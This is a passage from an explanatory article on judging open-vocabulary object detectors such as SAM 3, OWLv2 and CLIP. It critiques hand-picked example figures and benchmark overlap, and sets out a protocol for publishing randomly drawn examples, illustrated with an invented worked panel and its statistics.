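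The tables support the general impression. On SA-Co Gold, SAM 3 scored 54.1 for outlines, while OWLv2 scored 17.3 and a version partly trained on LVIS scored 24.6. SAM 3's lead was proportionally smaller for boxes on LVIS, where it scored 53.6 AP and the two versions of OWLv2 scored 35.2 and 45.5.

Much of SAM 3's lead on SA-Co Gold probably comes from its training data. Carion and colleagues say their human-checked training data comes from the same domain as the benchmark. The lighter SAM 3 from the comparison of food terms was tested on a slightly different version of the whole benchmark. It scored 23.7 when trained only on outside datasets, about the same as the better OWLv2, and 45.5 with the human-checked data added. The side-by-side pictures may therefore reflect training on similar phrases more than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

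A random sample would make such a comparison more informative. If the researchers drew 24 picture-phrase pairs at random, they could count how often both systems succeeded, both failed, or only one succeeded. Only the pairs on which the systems differ help to rank them. For example, SAM 3 alone might succeed on 10 pairs and OWLv2 alone on 2. If the systems were equally good, a split of those 12 pairs at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

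Chen and colleagues used heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the score for a name. They present "horse", "cat" and "airplane" as novel categories and compare their detector's heatmaps with those from BARON, an earlier detector. Their detector's heatmaps look more concentrated on the named objects, but Chen and colleagues don't say how they chose the pictures.

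A concentrated heatmap is weaker evidence than a correct box, because the detector may still give the object a low score or the wrong name. A heatmap for "zebra" on the horse picture would be a useful control. If it highlighted the same area just as strongly, the original heatmap might reflect the animal's prominence or general shape instead of the word "horse".

The horse panel also may not be evidence about novel categories. Chen and colleagues say they used the OV-COCO split, but they don't list its categories. In the usual version of that split, "horse" is a base category, so if they used it unchanged, the training images included boxes around horses.

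"Cat" and "airplane" are novel in that split, but the detector also trained on captions of COCO photographs, five per photograph. The paper's tables suggest that the captions mattered. The full detector had an AP50 of 36.9 on novel categories, compared with 33.1 for BARON. Its score fell to 33.2 without the part that learns from category words in the captions, and to 35.7 without the part that models relations between neighbouring objects. A reader who saw only the heatmaps might credit the relations with most of the improvement.

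OpenAI's blog post on CLIP instead shows one "random, non-cherry picked" prediction from each of CLIP's classifiers on various datasets. Random selection makes these examples much better evidence of typical performance than hand-picked ones, but they still cannot replace the scores for each dataset. CLIP was right on 88% of handwritten digits, so one randomly chosen digit would probably show a success. But people were right on 99.75%, so CLIP's error rate was 48 times theirs.

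### How to publish examples

Researchers can make a figure count as evidence by taking the following steps.

1. Before running the detector, write down the categories, the collection of pictures, the queries, the other names in the list, the threshold and the rule for a correct detection. Post a dated copy where others can read it.
2. Draw the categories at random and then draw one picture of each. Publish the random seed, which is the number that lets others repeat the draw.
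3. Run the detector once on each picture. If a software fault makes a second run necessary, report both runs.
4. Print every picture, including failures. If there are too many to print, print a random subset and post the rest online.
5. Show the hand-drawn box beside the detector's box, along with the score. Include near misses, such as a correct box just below the threshold.
6. Run the same checks on every success, not just on the ones that look doubtful.
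7. State the number of pictures tried, the threshold, the full list of names and the results of the exposure check in the caption.

Any hand-picked pictures should be in a separate figure that says the researchers chose them.

In this invented example of a panel, a tester has a list of 200 novel tools, with 20 pictures of each. The tester draws 24 tools at random and one picture for each. Every query contains the tool's name and four look-alikes. The tester set the threshold at 0.5 using other pictures.

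| Result | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Correct box with a score of at least 0.5 | 17 |
| Correct box with a score between 0.4 and 0.5 | 3 |
| Box on a look-alike | 2 |
| No box on any object | 2 |

The success rate is 17 out of 24 (71%), with a 95% Wilson interval of 51% to 85%. This estimate applies to listed tools in pictures like those in the collection. The tester drew the pictures at random, so they include good and bad viewpoints in roughly the same proportions as the collection.

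Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would raise the number of successes to 20. To check whether it would also add false boxes, the tester asks for one absent tool in each of the 24 pictures. The detector returns a false box in five pictures at a threshold of 0.5 and in 11 at 0.4. Showing the three near misses without these false boxes would make the lower threshold look better than it is.

The tester then runs the other checks on the 17 successes:

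- In three pictures, the query for an absent tool puts a box on the same object.
- In two, a box remains after the tester paints out the object. One of these is also among the three above.
- Seven of the names contain a familiar noun. In two of those pictures, the box stays when the tester changes the modifier, and neither picture failed another check.
- Asking for each name alone, without the look-alikes, changes nothing.

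Six pictures fail at least one check, which leaves 11 successes out of 24, or 46%, with an interval from 28% to 65%. This count is cautious because a detector that recognises pliers may also box them when asked for a trowel. A failed check therefore casts doubt on a success but doesn't prove that the detector ignored the name. The tester should publish the counts from before and after the checks.

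The caption could read: "These are all 24 pictures we tested, one for each of 24 tools drawn at random from 200. We ran the system once on each picture, with a threshold of 0.5 and four look-alikes in every query. It was correct on 17 pictures, and 11 of those results passed all checks. At least 100 training captions mention each of 15 tools, and fewer mention each of the other nine."

The detector found 13 of the 15 tools with many captions but only 4 of the 9 with few. If exposure made no difference, a split at least this unlikely would occur about 6% of the time, so the panel is only weak evidence that exposure helped. With 48 tools and the same proportions, that figure would fall to about 0.3%.
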